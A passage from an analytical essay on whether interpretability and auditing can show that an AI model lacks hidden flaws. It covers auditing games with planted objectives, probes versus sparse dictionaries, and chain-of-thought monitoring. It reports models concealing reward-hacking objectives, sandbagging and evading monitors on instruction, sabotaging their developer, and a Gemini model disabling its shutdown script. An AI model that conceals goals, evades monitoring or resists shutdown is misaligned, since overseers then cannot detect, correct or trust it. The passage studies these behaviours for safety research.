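*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. These networks are tiny, and their tasks have definite right answers. To prove that a chatbot never deceives anyone, a researcher would first need a formal definition of deception.

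### Searching for a flaw that somebody planted

Nobody can yet write such proofs for large language models, but researchers can plant a flaw in a model and measure how often investigators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective that involved reward hacking, and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective, and three teams found it.

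A team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic researchers had AI agents play it repeatedly. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, an agent began to suspect from an interpretability tool that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers had used the same game to develop the agents, so these figures may be too high.

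The successes are good evidence that partial tools can reveal a hidden objective. The failures are more relevant to claims of absence, because the model had a hidden objective every time and it was missed in 87 per cent of the single attempts.

Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this sort of test on 56 versions of one language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only chat with the model identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts, even though each attempt allowed ten guesses. The best extra tool, which used another AI system to write varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some versions, but did slightly worse on average than chat alone with the versions trained most strongly against confessing. Across all the tools, success on the hardest group averaged 22 per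 cent.

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of flaws, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If the audit finds only 22 per cent, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. Both results are useful evidence, but neither is nearly enough to show that the flaw is absent.

Anthropic has also tested the audits it performs before releasing a model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With only three saboteurs, an audit with a 37 per cent chance of detecting each one would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all three. The researchers limit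 their conclusion to saboteurs that have not learned to hide, which is right given how much concealment mattered in AuditBench.

It is also hard to know how well these rates apply to flaws that arise by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examines models with deliberately planted biases. An auditor limited to a model's inputs and outputs succeeded more often when the model mentioned its bias more often in its own text (a correlation of 0.79). A high success rate may therefore reflect how often the test model mentions its bias more than the quality of the audit.

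### Dictionaries against probes

If a sparse dictionary listed every feature that a network uses, one could search the list for signs of deceit. Present dictionaries are far too incomplete for this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known, and the dictionaries recovered only 9 per cent of those features. The figure may be different for real networks, where nobody knows the true features.

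In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared dictionaries with a much simpler tool, a linear probe, on the practical task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Their training examples included several jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a system into ignoring its rules. They tested the detectors on different jailbreaks and on innocent requests that looked harmful.

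The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector that used one dictionary feature could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it fitted them but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, and these did worse than probes on the original activations. The dictionary had discarded some of the information about harmful intent, so a researcher who failed to find that information in the dictionary could not have concluded that the network lacked it.

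The dictionary did help them notice that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data were formatted differently. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found that simpler methods could also reveal such data flaws.

After these results, the Google DeepMind team gave dictionary research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team argues that researchers should measure progress by whether a method helps with a concrete task instead of by reconstruction error. It still recommends dictionaries for discovering things nobody was looking for. Probes cannot do this because someone has to supply labelled examples of what they should detect.

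### Written reasoning as a model of the computation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other AI systems to monitor this text for signs of misconduct. The text is a simplified model of the computation that produces the answer. Unlike the other models discussed here, it comes from the target itself, and no inclusion rule ensures that it contains everything the answer depended on.

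A model's written reasoning can still be a good guide to why it did something. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by two instructions, one to finish a set of maths problems and one to allow the shutdown. The researchers tested this explanation by telling it that the shutdown took priority, and it then always complied.

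How much the text omits probably depends on how hard the task is. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, expects that a model working at the limit of its ability has to write down important intermediate steps because it needs them later. On an easier task, it may not need to write them down.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning,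 which fits Nanda's expectation.

These results make an absence of flagged misbehaviour weaker evidence that Astra behaves well, though they do not show that it evades monitoring when nobody asks it to. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, some of the difference could come from less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper describing such monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

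### Near-complete understanding or several partial checks

Some researchers think we would have to understand a network almost completely to justify calling it safe. They argue that a deceptive system can give whatever answers people want to hear, but that faking its internal steps would be much harder. Nanda once found this argument persuasive but now rejects it. He points out that inspecting a network also leaves room for error, and asks whether we would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of it to be sure we hadn't missed something.

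A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* replies that someone who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run that part and discard the rest. This would avoid the need to prove that the rest is harmless, but it would hurt performance with current methods, since GPT-4 predicted text much worse when researchers passed its activations through a dictionary of features. Another commenter says that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the small parts it covers. Nanda adds that the supposedly understood part may contain information nobody has noticed, for example in the exact strengths of its features.

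A percentage is also the wrong measure of completeness for a claim that a behaviour is absent. An explanation of the tampered loan scorer could account for more than 99.9 per cent of decisions and still miss the surname. A claim of absence depends on the most harm that the unexplained part could do, which compact proofs measure.

Nanda prefers a collection of imperfect checks, because checks of different kinds may miss different things. AuditBench gives this some support. Chat alone rarely exposed the models that flattered Anthropic researchers, and no tool that used activations helped. When the investigating agent could have those models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts. For a model biased against AI regulation, however, adding a sparse dictionary to chat raised the number of successes from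 one to eight out of 16 attempts.

But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points. The checks therefore tended to fail together on the best-concealed behaviours. This seriously weakens the case for combining checks, which depends on their failing separately.

Critics also object more broadly to settling for partial methods. One commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* thinks that much of the field has given up on the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. Others replied that most progress is incremental and that modest methods can greatly reduce the risk. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that when researchers judge methods by their results on set tasks, they keep the ones that score well, whether or not those methods add any understanding. This objection has some force for claims that a behaviour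 is absent, because the tasks contain only flaws that somebody thought to plant.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Nanda thinks no current approach, including his own collection of checks, would be highly reliable against systems much more capable than people. He thinks developers should use the checks anyway because they catch some problems. That seems right, as long as developers limit their claims to the behaviours and levels of concealment they have tested, as Treutlein and colleagues did.

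Researchers who work on AI control, which aims to keep a system safe even if it is trying to cause harm, put the limit outside the network. If a bank's payment software refuses any transfer above £100, a chatbot that uses the software cannot send more than that in one transfer, whatever its network contains. This limit serves the same purpose as the 2.2 points in the loan scorer, and someone can check it by examining the payment software, as long as the chatbot cannot change that software.
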